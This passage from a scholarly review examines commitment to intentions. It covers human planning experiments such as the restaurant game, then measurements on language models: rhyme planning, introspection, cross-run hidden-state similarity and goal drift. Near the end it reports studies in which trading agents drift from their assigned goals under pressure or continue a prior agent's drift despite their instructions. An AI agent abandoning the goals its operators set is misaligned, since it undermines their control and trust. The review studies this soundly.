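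Some of the random drifts had similar effects. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, players kept their original goal in 30 of 41 cases, while the model did so in 26 of 52. When a drift left the original restaurant farther away, players kept it in 12 of 14 cases and the model in none of 10. Cheng and colleagues call this tendency goal perseverance.

The experiment comes close to providing the evidence that the descriptive claim about intention requires. The player's first turn indicates which restaurant she has chosen before it is clear whether she will persist. But the turn does not prove that she has settled on that restaurant, since the reward maximiser also turns one way or the other without settling on anything. The experiment also records only where she ends up, so it cannot distinguish a player who never reconsidered from one who reconsidered and kept her original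 choice.

Players who turned later were more likely to keep their goal, and each extra step before the turn raised the odds of keeping it by about 22 per cent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that longer deliberation strengthens commitment. But they calculated this figure over all ten rounds, and a player who turns late has fewer steps left in which a random drift could carry her towards the other restaurant.

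### Why players kept the worse goal

The reward maximiser lost no points for changing its plan. *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, a workshop paper by Cheng, Zhao and colleagues on the same game, gives its rewards as 30 points for reaching a restaurant and minus 1/30 of a point for each step, with no deduction for working out a new route. A person needs time and some effort to notice that she has been moved, compare the distances again and change direction. Even a small penalty for switching could outweigh two extra keypresses, and a reward maximiser with that penalty might keep to its plan too. The comparison therefore shows that people do not behave like this particular model, but it does not rule out a reward maximiser that behaves as they do.

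The workshop paper also reports a test of whether players kept their goal just because they lacked time to replan. After every drift, the screen went blank for two seconds in one group and five seconds in another. In each of these groups, 30 per cent of players kept their original goal in the last round, compared with 70 per cent of those who had no pause. Two seconds to think apparently removed more than half of the perseverance, but three more seconds made no difference, which suggests that the players who still kept their goal were not just short of time.

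These results are preliminary, because each pause group had only twenty people and Cheng and colleagues were still recruiting. Six people out of twenty is compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 54 per cent. Besides giving the player time, the pause may have led her to reconsider a decision she would otherwise have left alone, because a blank screen interrupts what she is doing and may prompt her to look at the map afresh.

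In *Because I want to* (Chu and Schulz, 2022), as Cheng and colleagues describe it, adults and children aged four to six saw cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and chose between them. They tended to stay with their choice even when it later became the more costly one. Switching would have required almost no replanning, so the effort of replanning explains little of this persistence. However, someone who has chosen to help the lost kitten may feel that switching would let it down, which is an ordinary reason to stay with the choice.

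Chu and Schulz propose that adopting a goal is rewarding in itself, because it immediately gives a person information about what to do and how to do it. If so, people may keep their goals partly because they like having them. A reward maximiser that valued its current goal in this way would also have a reason to keep it, so this explanation does not obviously require any state other than desire.

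Sunk costs are a poor explanation for how people played the restaurant game. Until the player turned, her route had favoured neither restaurant, so switching would waste none of those steps. Her only move towards the original restaurant in particular was one keypress, which the drift had cancelled. At most, she might be reluctant to waste the thought that went into choosing it.

Habit is harder to rule out. About nine in ten of the random drifts left the original restaurant better than the other, so players could learn over the nine practice rounds to carry on without comparing the distances, and then do the same in the tenth. Bratman could accept this explanation, since on his account a good habit can make it reasonable not to reconsider. But the habit might be specific to this game. If so, players should carry on less often in the last round when half the drifts in the practice rounds favour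 switching. Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

An even simpler habit could account for some of the result. A player who presses left and sees the figure go right may press left again before thinking. This puts her back in the middle, where the restaurants are equally far away. If every player did this and then chose at random, half of them would reach the original restaurant. The 70 per cent in the 2023 experiment is clearly higher than that. But Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another fifty people in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, and only 56 per cent kept their goal, which is hard to distinguish from half.

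They point out that in the first nine rounds of this repetition, players went to the worse restaurant only 1.8 per cent of the time, so the players were not generally careless. This is some evidence that they paid attention to the map, but players who carried on without thinking would also have made few mistakes in those rounds, because carrying on was usually right.

### Playing in company

The same study tested whether other people affect commitment, with fifty participants in each of three further experiments. In one, a second person sat behind the player and read a book, and the player believed this was an assistant who could help with computer problems. In another, a reward maximiser moved a second figure around the grid, but the player thought that a participant in a separate room controlled it. In the last, two participants sat at opposite sides of a table and played on the same grid.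 Players who shared a grid knew that their tasks were independent and that both could go to the same restaurant.

The table compares the last round in these experiments with the earlier ones.

| Situation in the last round | People | Kept the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone, 2023 experiment** | 50 | 70% |
| **Alone, two-second pause** | 20 | 30% |
| **Alone, five-second pause** | 20 | 30% |
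| **Alone, repetition** | 50 | 56% |
| **Someone reading in the room** | 50 | 86% |
| **Beside a reward maximiser** | 50 | 88% |
| **Beside another person** | 50 | 92% |

People seem to keep their goals more often when they are observed than when they play alone, though the size of the effect depends on which solo group is used for comparison. The workshop paper compared 86 per cent for observed players with 70 per cent for the solo players from 2023, and the difference was only borderline (*p* = 0.054). The difference is clear when the comparison is with the solo players in the repetition, of whom 56 per cent kept their goal. If we pool the two solo groups, the figure is 63 per cent, and a difference of 23 points would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

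This makes it plausible that some players persevered to look consistent, or at least not to look indecisive. The person with the book had no stake in the game and was not supposed to watch. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when someone else is present, players judge their own conduct as the public might, and giving up a goal they have already shown then seems wrong. It is less likely that the players simply tried harder, because they did worse in the last round than those who played alone. In the other rounds, that person's presence made no detectable difference to how efficiently they moved.

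People who played alone may also have wanted to look consistent. They knew they were in a study, and anyone used to being judged may imagine an audience. The experiments show that commitment is stronger when other people are present, but they cannot rule out that concern about appearances explains part of the commitment people show when alone.

A companion on the grid also affected which restaurant people chose. Players went to a different restaurant from the reward maximiser in 70 per cent of rounds, and pairs of people went to different restaurants in 66 per cent. If they had ignored each other, as the instructions allowed, both figures should have been about 50 per cent.

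When the reward maximiser turned first, players went to a different restaurant in 71 per cent of rounds. When the player turned first, the two ended up at different restaurants in 16 of 29 rounds, about what one would expect by chance. Players apparently treated a restaurant as taken once the other figure had turned towards it, as drivers do with a parking space that someone else is approaching. But the player turned first in only 29 of the 500 rounds, because the program usually turned early.

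When both players turned towards the same restaurant at once, they kept their first choice 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent when one turned first. Players could therefore give up a goal after showing it, for a reason they cared about, even one the instructions had told them to disregard.

Cheng and colleagues studied timing with a program that estimates, after each step, how likely the player is to be heading for each restaurant. Players who shared a grid took longer to reveal where they were going. The delay was noticeable from about 20 to 47 per cent of the way through the route when they shared the grid with the reward maximiser, and from about 13 to 93 per cent when they shared it with another person. The reader in the room did not delay players, so being near someone is not enough to cause the delay. Players who shared a grid were probably waiting to see what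 the other player would do.

People also expect this consistency from others. In two experiments reported in *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), participants predicting someone's actions expected her plans to stay consistent with her intentions when her desires conflicted. If observers generally reason like this, a player who shows a goal and then drops it will mislead them. This supports Bratman's point that steadiness helps people plan around one another, although nobody in the restaurant game needed to plan around anyone else.

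### Giving up an option

In goal perseverance, the player keeps to a plan after something disrupts it. Cheng and colleagues also looked for commitment before any disruption. In the second experiment of the 2023 paper, barriers formed crossroads where one path led to only one restaurant and the other kept both within reach. The paths were equally efficient, so the reward maximiser did not favour either. Twenty people each played 240 rounds on such maps, mixed with rounds on other maps to disguise the purpose.

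When the crossroads came at the start or after one step, players took the path to a single restaurant 43 or 44 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from half. The estimated rate was 65 per cent after two steps, 86 per cent after four and 80 per cent after six. Cheng and colleagues call this self-binding, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without going to them. Bratman had treated such binding as a special case, but these players did it in an ordinary task without being asked.

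Suppose a player has decided on the restaurant on the left. The open path gets her there just as quickly, and she can ignore the other restaurant, so having chosen a goal does not by itself explain why she avoids that path. Cheng and colleagues therefore reject the simplest model of commitment, in which an agent picks one goal at random and pursues it. Such an agent would persevere after a drift but would not bind itself.

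Sixty-one people took part in an online repeat of the experiment. Thirty-one of them faced a choice between a closed path and an open one. They took the closed path 64 per cent of the time after four steps, but only 34 per cent when the choice came immediately. The other thirty saw the same barriers, with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths stayed open. They took the corresponding path 48 per cent of the time after four steps and 45 per cent when the choice came immediately, neither reliably different from half. The layout of the barriers therefore cannot explain the first group's preference for the closed path after four steps.

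The early preference for the open path makes sense if players had not yet decided and wanted to keep both options. It is also a problem for the idea that people only want to save themselves thought. If that were their only aim, they should have preferred the closed path from the start, because it leaves only one destination to think about.

Self-binding is stronger evidence of commitment than goal perseverance because neither path requires a change of plan, so the effort of switching cannot directly explain the choice. Sunk costs don't explain it either, since both paths lead to the restaurant the player wants. But a reward maximiser could still choose the path that closes off the other restaurant if it found it tiring to keep ignoring that restaurant, or expected to be distracted by it later.

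The last round of the original crossroads experiment tested goal perseverance again. A planned drift left players equally far from both restaurants, and 19 of 20 returned to their first goal, compared with 11 of 20 runs of the model. This test is less demanding than the first experiment because players lost nothing by keeping their first goal, so even a very slight reluctance to replan would be enough to produce this result.

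Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, explain self-binding by supposing that people act for an imagined observer. Their model works as follows:

1. The agent starts out as a reward maximiser that values both restaurants.
2. After each step, it calculates how likely an observer would think each restaurant is to be its goal.
3. Once these two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, it chooses one restaurant at random, with the likelier one having the better chance.
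4. It then ignores the reward for the other restaurant and gets an extra reward for moves that make its choice easier to recognise.

The agent therefore acts before it has an intention and forms one partly by interpreting its own actions. At a crossroads near the start, an observer cannot yet tell where the agent is going, so the agent has no preference. Later, the agent avoids the open path because an observer could not tell from that path which restaurant the agent had chosen.

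Cheng and colleagues fitted two numbers, the 0.08 threshold and the weight of the extra reward, to the human choices. The model then closely matched the rise in self-binding across the five distances, with a correlation of 0.98, though a high correlation is easier to get with so few points. With the same two numbers, the model returned to its first goal in 90 per cent of runs after the planned drift. It does not explain why people preferred the open path at the start in the online experiment, since it predicts no preference at that point.

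Sixty people also saw recorded routes and guessed where each figure was going. After eight steps, their average confidence in the true destination was 73 per cent for routes taken by people, 75 per cent for the model's and 66 per cent for the reward maximiser's. Human routes are therefore easier to read than the reward maximiser's, but this does not show that players chose them for that reason. Someone who took the closed path to avoid being distracted would be just as easy to read, even if she had never thought about an observer.

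### Planning the next goal early

Bratman's planners often settle a later step before they finish the current one. To look for this, which they call a temporal leap, Cheng and colleagues had twenty people play a game like Pac-Man in the last experiment of the 2023 paper. The grid always contained two dots. When the player ate one, a new one appeared elsewhere, so one dot was always left over from the previous choice. If players had already planned to eat that one next, they should favour it over the new one.

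When both dots were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57 per cent of the time (odds of 1.34 to 1). They also set off towards it slightly sooner, after 353 milliseconds rather than 405. Players chose the old dot 17 per cent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4 per cent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the old one. The reward maximiser showed no preference for old dots.

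The effect is small, and players mostly went to whichever dot was nearer. A simpler explanation for the effect is that players had already had time to find the old dot and plan a route to it, but still had to notice the new one. This would make them choose the old dot more often and set off sooner, even if they had not decided to eat it next.

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, looked for similar commitments to partial plans in fifty Chinese children aged five and six. Only the six-year-olds kept to such plans, a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.51). In Chu and Schulz's kitten task, some of the children who kept their choice were only four. They may have done so at a younger age because they were already pursuing the goal, while Zhai and colleagues tested goals that children would pursue later. But the tasks differ in many other ways too.

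The children who committed more also tended to use more proactive control, which means preparing attention in advance instead of reacting when something happens. The correlation was 0.40, and Zhai and colleagues found a positive relation in both age groups, so it is not just a result of older children doing better at both tasks. This fits the view that keeping to a plan takes effort. If children kept to a plan only because they failed to notice anything better, we might expect those with weaker control of their attention to commit the most. However, children have to remember a plan to keep it, and better attention may only be helping them remember.

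Recent brain research, which Cheng and colleagues review briefly, also connects commitment with attention. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), whose first author is not the philosopher Richard Holton, link goal commitment to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. On their account, commitment narrows attention to what matters for the current goal, so people notice alternatives less. This resembles Bratman's filter, but a person could stay with a goal because she had stopped noticing alternatives, without ever deciding to treat the question as settled.

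Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) offer a computational explanation. They found, according to Cheng and colleagues, that people tend to judge whether to persist by the progress they have made, instead of constantly recalculating what lies ahead. This shortcut is often sensible, since someone who has done most of a task usually has little left to do, but it leads to a sunk-cost error when the remaining work is no longer worth doing. It explains little about the restaurant game, where players had made equal progress towards both restaurants when they turned.

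### Plans in everyday life

These games last a few minutes, whereas Ana has to keep her plan from Monday to Friday. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has studied how people carry out plans over longer periods. He distinguishes a goal intention from an implementation intention, which specifies when, where and how to act on the goal. Ana's goal intention is to visit her sister, and her implementation intention might be to buy the ticket at the station when she leaves work on Wednesday.

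In early December, participants in a study by Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter (1997) listed projects they wanted to complete over the Christmas holiday. Four weeks after the holiday, the researchers asked them whether they had finished. According to Cheng and colleagues, people instructed to make more detailed plans completed their projects more often.

Such plans could help without making anyone more reluctant to reconsider. If Ana decides to buy the ticket when she leaves work, leaving work may remind her to do it. Without that reminder, she might forget the ticket while still intending to go. A follow-up questionnaire records whether participants completed their projects but not whether they reconsidered them. The study is therefore better evidence for filling in a partial plan than for treating the plan as settled. It also doesn't test spontaneous commitment, because participants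 had to think about their goals and write them down.

People who keep a plan for months may do so because they enjoy carrying it out. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (2025) reports a year-long study of New Year's resolutions in the United States. Adults mostly made resolutions as a means to something else, but whether they kept them depended more on how rewarding they found the activity in itself. The same pattern appeared among adults in China, and in a study that counted the steps Americans walked over two weeks. These are correlations, so people may also come to enjoy what they are already managing to do. But the results fit Alonso's suggestion that ordinary intentions last largely because of the reasons behind them. Someone who runs all year because she likes it may never have to resist the thought of giving up.

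## Measurements on language models

A psychologist can surprise a player with the last round of the restaurant game only once, because the player will expect it the second time. Researchers can repeat the same moment as often as they like with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. They can also read and change the numbers inside the program while it runs. But they can't assume that a language model has any intentions to measure.

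### Do language models have intentions?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say that to have beliefs, desires and intentions, a system needs both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They think language models meet the first condition. For example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then work out what was on each square of the board from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

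Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about the second condition. The best evidence for it comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools. Such an agent breaks a task into parts, often writes out a list of steps, follows the list, and tries something else when a test fails. If Ana did this, we would say she had a plan. But the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour comes from several rounds of training and instruction with no clear order of priority. The first point seems the least troubling, since Ana can intend to do something because her employer asked her to.

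Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour greatly, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to a single goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess in one does not share the goal of an agent writing a poem in another. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied behaviour, and what the model writes may not always match what it believes. They leave the question open and call for research on whether a model's strategies persist when the prompt changes.

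The second reply is hard to test, because almost any output might please somebody. The first is more promising, but it requires stability only within a conversation, where the plan the agent wrote at the start is still in its context, the text that the model processes before producing each new token. The agent could follow that plan without having settled on anything itself, as Ana might follow a shopping list that someone else wrote.

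Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, allowed that a model may briefly coordinate its outputs within a session, but thought it probably lacked the lasting, layered intentions that support long-term planning. Coding agents have since weakened the case against planning more than the case against lasting intentions, because an agent can finish a long task by consulting its notes.

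### A rhyme chosen in advance

The philosopher Iwan Williams takes five marks of intention from the philosophical literature and checks which of them a model's internal states have, rather than seeking a yes-or-no answer about whether it has intentions. He describes the result as mixed in the abstract of his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, listed on PhilPeople. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*, he goes through the argument and says that models probably fall furthest short on commitment.

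The first mark is that an intention directs action, whereas a belief describes the world. Intentions can also concern the near or distant future, be specific or abstract, and they constrain further planning. The remaining mark is commitment, by which Williams means both settling on one of several incompatible options and resisting reconsideration.

One of his candidates is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues found by studying how models pick up a task from examples. If a prompt lists "rich, poor" and "young, old" and ends with "up", a model will answer "down". The researchers extracted a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent the task of giving the opposite. When they added this pattern while the model was processing the word "common", with no examples, it answered "rare". The pattern directs what the model does and is abstract, because it works for many words.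 But the examples in the prompt activate it, so it is more like an instruction currently in force than a decision between options.

Williams's other candidate comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether it looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. They found that an internal feature for "rabbit", a pattern of activity that promotes this word, was already active before that line began. Suppressing the feature made "rabbit" an unlikely ending. The feature also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, so the model was writing towards its ending.

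More than one model plans its rhymes ahead. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, added a vector to models' internal activity at the end of a poem's first line, which changed both the later rhyme and the words leading up to it. They report the same kind of planning in answers to questions, and in models with as few as a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), smaller than earlier work had suggested.

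The "rabbit" feature shapes the words before the last one, much as Ana's intention to take the train shaped what she did on the days before Friday. However, Williams points out that features for "grab it" and "habit" were active at the same time and also influenced what the model wrote. Since a model picks each token partly at random, it might end the poem with "rabbit" seven times out of ten and with another rhyme the rest of the time. He concludes that such features bias the outcome without committing the model to it.

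The varying endings are weak evidence against commitment, because someone can intend to do something and still not do it. Bratman's cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore and sometimes rides past it. The influence of the rival words is stronger evidence, because an intention is supposed to keep incompatible options out of further planning, and here several rival words help to shape the line.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that human planners do something similar. People know that plans go wrong, so they keep a Plan B in mind and often choose and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B available. Ana might pay extra for a refundable train ticket because her friend has a free seat in the car. The possible lift then influences how she carries out her plan to take the train, but we would still say she is committed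 to the train.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because Ana uses her fallback only if something goes wrong with the train, whereas the model can end on "habit" when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit". Its state looks more like a set of Holton's partial intentions, each aimed at one way of completing the rhyme. If so, the model could be committed to producing a rhyme without being committed to any particular word.

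None of this tests stability. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature removes the candidate intention, much as deleting Monday's decision from Ana's memory would. If she then stayed at home, we would learn that the decision had made a difference, but not how easily she would have changed her mind. The rhyme experiments are therefore good evidence that models plan a few words ahead, but almost no evidence about whether they keep a plan when they have a reason to drop it.

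Friedman and Duede conclude more generally that researchers can't identify a mental state from internal activity alone. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it, in Bratman's sense of taking it for granted for some practical purpose. Both states would guide what a model writes, and a program trained to detect one from the model's activity might just as well be detecting the other. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see how the model's behaviour changes.

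Friedman and Duede compare this to research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had mapped how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but only observations of the fish catching prey showed that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. Using narrow signals, the scientists then discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history.

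Friedman and Duede's argument applies particularly well to stability, because whether an agent would reopen a question depends on what it would do in situations that have not arisen. But behavioural evidence also has limits, as Bratman's video games showed. Friedman and Duede accept that internal findings are relevant, but object to starting with them.

### Recognising an inserted word

The rhyme study relies on researchers to interpret the model's internal activity. In another 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic tested whether models have some access to their own internal states. A model might make up a plausible description of such states, so the researchers planted a known concept in the model's activity and checked whether it affected what the model reported.

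In the experiment most relevant to intention, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to give that word. The model typically called the word an accident. In a second condition, they also planted the word's concept in the model's internal activity before the answer, and the model then accepted the word as its own more often. The visible text was the same in both conditions, so the model must have been drawing on some trace of its earlier internal state. Only some models did this, and not reliably. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall in the study's tests.

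This is better evidence of an intention than consistent text would be, because it separates what the model was about to write from what appears on the page. But the experiment tests only whether the model can recognise a departure from what it was going to write, not whether it would return to its original course. If Ana finds herself on the wrong train and says she didn't mean to take it, we learn that she intended to take another, but we have to see whether she gets off to know if she still does.

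*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) uses the word "intention" much more loosely, for the whole internal state that exists before a model puts anything into words. It proposes measures of that state, including its entropy (roughly, how spread out the possibilities are). By this definition, every model has an intention before every answer, even when several continuations are equally likely. This state may be useful to measure, but the definition leaves out settling on a course of action, which distinguishes an intention from a desire.

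### Agreement between repeated runs

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, measure what they call representational commitment. They run an agent several times on the same question and compare its internal states across runs. If the states are alike by a certain step, they say the agent has settled.

Mehta and Datta's main agent used Llama-3.1-70B to answer questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking up information. At each step, the agent wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and received the result. Mehta and Datta selected 100 questions, half of them easy comparisons and half needing several searches, and ran the agent ten times on each with some randomness in the model's output. They discarded 12 runs with incomplete recordings, which left 988.

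At the end of each step they recorded the hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers taken from one layer of the network. They compared two such lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the hidden states from *n* runs at the same step, the measure is the average over all pairs:

similarity = sum of cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) over all pairs ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1) / 2].

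Ten runs make 45 pairs. Mehta and Datta then measured how much the finished runs varied in length by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the mean. The result is 0.04 for runs of 12 and 13 steps, and 0.67 for runs of 5 and 25 steps.

Runs varied less on questions where the hidden states at the fourth step were more similar. The correlation was −0.35 across the 94 questions with enough data, so similarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in variability. Mehta and Datta found this by searching 55 combinations of step and layer, but the result remained significant after a correction for the size of the search.

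Much of the correlation arises because runs that retrieve the same passages have similar hidden states, which reflect the text so far, and also tend to proceed in the same way. The overlap in retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for this overlap, the hidden states had no detectable association with variability. The original correlation also came almost entirely from the easy questions, where it was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones.

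Similarity also did not indicate whether the agent was right. It averaged 0.90 on 62 questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly, and 0.93 on 21 questions where it mostly gave the same wrong answer. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Mehta and Datta repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. The correlation at the fourth step reached −0.65 with Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 with Phi-3-Medium, though in different layers. With Llama on StrategyQA, another set of questions, the correlation was −0.83 at the third step. The association therefore does not depend on one model or one set of questions. But all three models date from 2024, and Mehta and Datta did not test whether shared evidence explains the association as thoroughly outside the original experiment.

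Even a perfect correlation would not measure commitment in Bratman's sense, because the measure compares separate runs and does not track whether a choice changes within a run. If half the players in the restaurant game chose the left restaurant and half the right, and all of them kept to their choice after a drift, comparing them would suggest that nothing was settled, although each player was committed. Conversely, ten reward maximisers that started closer to the left restaurant would all head left and look committed, but each would turn round as soon as a drift put it closer to the right one.

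Mehta and Datta reserve the term "premature commitment" for cases where early settling shuts out evidence that should have changed the agent's course, and say they observed none. They think the measure has a practical use. From three unfinished runs, their monitor could distinguish questions with stable runs from questions with variable ones, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A designer could use this to decide which questions need more runs or a human check.

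They also tried to make the agent steadier by adding an instruction at the third step to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. For comparison, they added nothing in a second condition and neutral text of the same length in a third. All three conditions shared the same history up to that point.

| | No addition | Neutral text | Told to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity of hidden states** | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
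| **Variation in length of runs** | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| **Correct answers** | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28 per cent compared with the neutral text, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with no added text, the reduction was 15 per cent, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the 28 per cent gap therefore comes from the neutral text, which seems to have made the agent's behaviour vary more. The neutral text also made the hidden states more alike, so more similar hidden states do not in themselves make behaviour steadier. Neither addition improved accuracy, and Mehta and Datta advise against general use of the instruction because it could entrench a wrong interpretation.

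The agent varied less in how it went about the task just after it was told to commit to a strategy. This is best understood as a response to text in the context.

### Consistency that comes from the transcript

A model can also give consistent answers without having decided on anything at the start. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking questions. A person in the chatbot's place would choose an object at the beginning, such as a teapot, and answer accordingly. The chatbot can play without choosing one, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. When the user gives up, it can name an object that fits all its answers.

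A tester can expose this by returning to the same point in the conversation and asking for the object again. Suppose the answers so far fit a teapot, a lamp and a clock, and the chatbot is equally likely to name each. Two attempts will then produce the same object only a third of the time, whereas Ana would say "teapot" every time.

The answers are consistent with one another because each new one takes the earlier ones into account. Someone who read only the finished conversation would find no contradiction and might conclude that the chatbot had kept to one object all along. The example does not prove that models never choose in advance, and the rhyme experiments suggest that they sometimes do over short distances. If a model wrote "teapot" in a private note before the game, it would give the same object each time, but the note would be enough to explain why.

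Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, they had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its evaluations shifted toward the position it had argued, and they shifted more when the researchers gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. People show the same pattern, which psychologists usually explain by a need to see oneself as consistent.

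The essay was still in the model's context when the model gave its evaluation. Someone who writes in praise of a politician probably thinks well of him, and someone who chose to write the essay probably thinks even better of him. A program that is good at predicting text should pick up both regularities, so it could reproduce the effect of choice without any need to be consistent. The result also concerns an attitude rather than an intention, since the model had not settled on doing anything. A more informative test would be to remove the essay from the context and check whether the shift remained.

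Researchers have also looked for escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing project because one has already invested in it. In *Getting Out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave language models a two-stage investment task. A model that decided alone mostly weighed costs and benefits sensibly and showed little escalation. When several agents discussed the decision as equals, they almost always put more money into the failing option.

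The lone investors did not show the escalation seen in the groups, which suggests that the models do not simply have a habit of sticking with their choices. In the groups, each agent's context included messages from others who supported the investment, so the agents may have been agreeing with one another rather than keeping to a plan. Even without this problem, escalation would be doubtful evidence of a stable intention, because it may only be a response to sunk costs.

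### Keeping a goal through a long task

Long tasks are more like Ana's week, because an agent has to keep pursuing its goal while other things happen. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal at the start of a simulated stock-trading task and then pressured them towards competing goals. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context as it got longer.

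An agent that keeps to its goal for 100,000 tokens has a stability that matters to its users. But the instructions that set the goal stayed in the context throughout, so the agent may have been obeying them afresh at every step. Similarly, if Ana had learned to follow any note she saw, and a note reading "Take the 9:00" hung in front of her all week, she would reliably catch the train whether or not she had ever decided to.

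A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), tested newer models in the same trading environment. They mostly kept to the goal, even under pressure. The researchers then started some of them partway through, with a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted. Many continued the drift, although the original goal was still in their instructions. GPT-5.1 was the most resistant.

These agents had not departed from the goal themselves, and the task had given them no new reason to abandon it. If they had settled on the goal they were given, they should have treated the earlier trades as mistakes and returned to the goal. Those that kept drifting seem to have followed the record of actions attributed to them. An agent with the same disposition could look steadfast if its record showed steady pursuit of the goal.

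## What a test of commitment in an artificial agent needs

An agent can keep to a goal because the goal is in its record, because it has a habit of carrying on, or because changing course would leave it worse off. A test of commitment therefore needs situations in which these causes would produce different behaviour. Computer scientists have proposed several formal criteria for attributing intentions to artificial agents, but most check only whether an agent is pursuing a goal, which a reward maximiser also does.

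### Existing criteria of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were sure to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it. The definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them.

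A tester can bring about the outcome an agent seems to be aiming for and watch whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. This is good evidence that the hints were aimed at that word, but not that GPT-4 was committed to the goal, because the goal came from the prompt and no rival goal became more attractive.

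Ward and colleagues set aside intentions for the future, though they claim to meet Hal Ashton's condition that an agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions. They do this by treating the agent as choosing a whole policy, which fixes what it will do in every situation. But "always head for the nearer restaurant" is also a policy. An agent that follows it will abandon the left restaurant as soon as a drift brings the right one closer, and it still counts as committed to its future moves. On this approach, commitment is an assumption about how agents decide, so no test could show that an agent lacks it.

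Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, require even less. They argue that a program can act with intent even if it has only learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and never works out the consequences. They use a legal definition under which someone intends a result if she wants it, believes her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition may be enough for judging a harm already done, but it doesn't require her to stick to anything.

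Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close an agent comes to doing everything it could to reach an outcome. If *p* is the probability that the agent reaches it, and *p*max and *p*min are the probabilities under the best and worst policies for reaching it, then

intention quotient = (*p* − *p*min) / (*p*max − *p*min).

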